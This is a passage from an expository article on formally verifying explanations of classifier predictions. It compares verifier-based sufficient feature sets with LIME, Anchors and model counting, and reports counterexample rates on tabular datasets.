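These networks are small, with fewer than 1,500 hidden neurons in the digit classifier and only two convolutional layers in each of the other two. The allowed changes are also small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues chose this limit because the CIFAR-10 network was not very robust.

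The last two rows show that the sets found by Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets rarely guarantee the same prediction under every change in a range. This doesn't mean that either method searched badly, because neither is meant to provide that guarantee. Anchors looks for sets that preserve the prediction for most random replacements, and Sufficient Input Subsets tests one fixed replacement.

De Palma and colleagues work with much larger networks, including a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. The classifier came from research on training networks to be provably robust, and such training also makes networks easier to verify. Many queries still time out. When one does, the ordinary loop keeps the region to be safe, so the set remains sufficient but may not be irreducible. For one digit, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the set covered so much of the image that De Palma and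 colleagues considered it too large to be meaningful.

They therefore sort regions into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary, those with a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Undecided regions still vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and suggested how the digit could turn into another.

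A counterexample found in this way doesn't prove that a region is necessary. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine features, the ordinary loop proved that features 6, 7 and 9 were sufficient. When the undecided feature 7 could vary, the verifier also found a counterexample for feature 8, so feature 8 matters only if feature 7 may change too.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which improves on VeriX, suggests using approximation to handle larger networks. Approximation would bring back some of the uncertainty that proofs are meant to remove.

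### Checking heuristic explanations

Verifiers can also check explanations from other methods. In the study of boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues translated each model into a logical formula. A solver then searched for any combination of feature values that matched the explanation but received a different prediction.

One of their models classifies animals. Anchors explained the model's prediction of "reptile" for a pit viper by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver's repaired explanation uses six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

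The main audit covered every distinct record in five tabular datasets. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

LIME ranks features instead of choosing a set, so Ignatiev and colleagues took the same number of its top features as an irreducible explanation of the same prediction contained. LIME could therefore fail only by ranking the wrong features highest, not by returning too few.

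This test is strict because a single counterexample fails an explanation, even one that holds for 99 percent of inputs. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues instead used a solver to estimate how often Anchors' explanations hold, meaning the share of inputs matching an explanation that receive the same prediction. They used neural networks with weights of only 1 or −1 and about 25 neurons per layer, and explained 300 records from each of three tabular datasets.

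Anchors reported about 99 percent on all three datasets. The solver's estimates averaged 13 percentage points lower for loans, 25 for reoffending and 34 for income. When the solver counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original record, the gaps narrowed to 8, 21 and 20 points.

Some of the gap may arise because the solver counts every combination of feature values equally, while Anchors samples from an estimate of the real data. An explanation could hold for nearly all real people but fail for many combinations that never occur. The gaps are smaller near the original record, which is consistent with this, but they are still too large to ignore.

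In the 2026 study of additive models, Bassan and colleagues held the set of inputs fixed and replaced each of the verifier's proofs with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took 5 to 7 seconds instead of 133 to 318, and the resulting explanations were smaller. But the verifier could confirm only 31 percent of them as sufficient on one credit dataset and 25 percent on the other. They attribute this to peaks and dips between the tested values.

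All three audits used tabular data and models much simpler than an ImageNet classifier. They show that sampling can badly overstate how reliable an explanation is, but their error rates don't carry over to saliency maps of photographs.

### A guarantee about nearby images

A deletion map is meant to show what would happen if a region were absent, but a proof about small changes covers only inputs close to the original. Suppose a model predicts "dog" when $2a - 1$ is positive, where $a$ is the brightness of the dog's face, here 0.8. If the brightness may change by up to 0.01, the score stays between 0.58 and 0.62, so the loop frees the face and returns an empty set. Replacing the face with a grey of 0.4 lowers the score to −0.2, and the model no longer predicts "dog". A deletion map would therefore be correct to mark the face, even though the proof is also correct.

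Conversely, the loop may keep a patch of sky because one precise pattern of faint noise in it would change the prediction, even if painting the whole patch grey would not.

The size of the set depends heavily on the range. On the digits, the sets that Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found averaged 59 pixels when each pixel could change by 0.007, and 219 when it could change by 0.012. A small set may therefore result from a narrow range or a robust network, rather than from the network using only a small part of the image.

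A proof that allowed every possible pixel value outside the explanation would not depend on choosing a replacement such as grey or blur. But those regions could then contain anything, including a clear picture of a cat, so the explanation might have to keep most of the photo to guarantee the label "dog". Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, describe the same problem in tabular data, where explanations become unnecessarily long because the solver has to consider combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

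One prediction can have several irreducible explanations, so Yu and colleagues also score each feature by the share of these explanations that contain it. In the five-region model, where any region may be hidden, the irreducible sets are AB and CD. A, B, C and D each score 1/2, and E, the grass, correctly scores 0. But the scores would be the same if the sets were AC and BD, so they don't show which regions work together.

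Proofs about small changes are most useful when small changes are the main concern. VeriX's tests included a network for guiding aircraft along a taxiway, where it matters whether slight disturbances in the camera image could change the output. For the largest network in those tests, VeriX reported 8,815 seconds per explanation. The method of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues took 36 seconds with the same architecture, although they compared this with VeriX's published time instead of running both methods themselves. Their explanations contained about 700 pixels on average.
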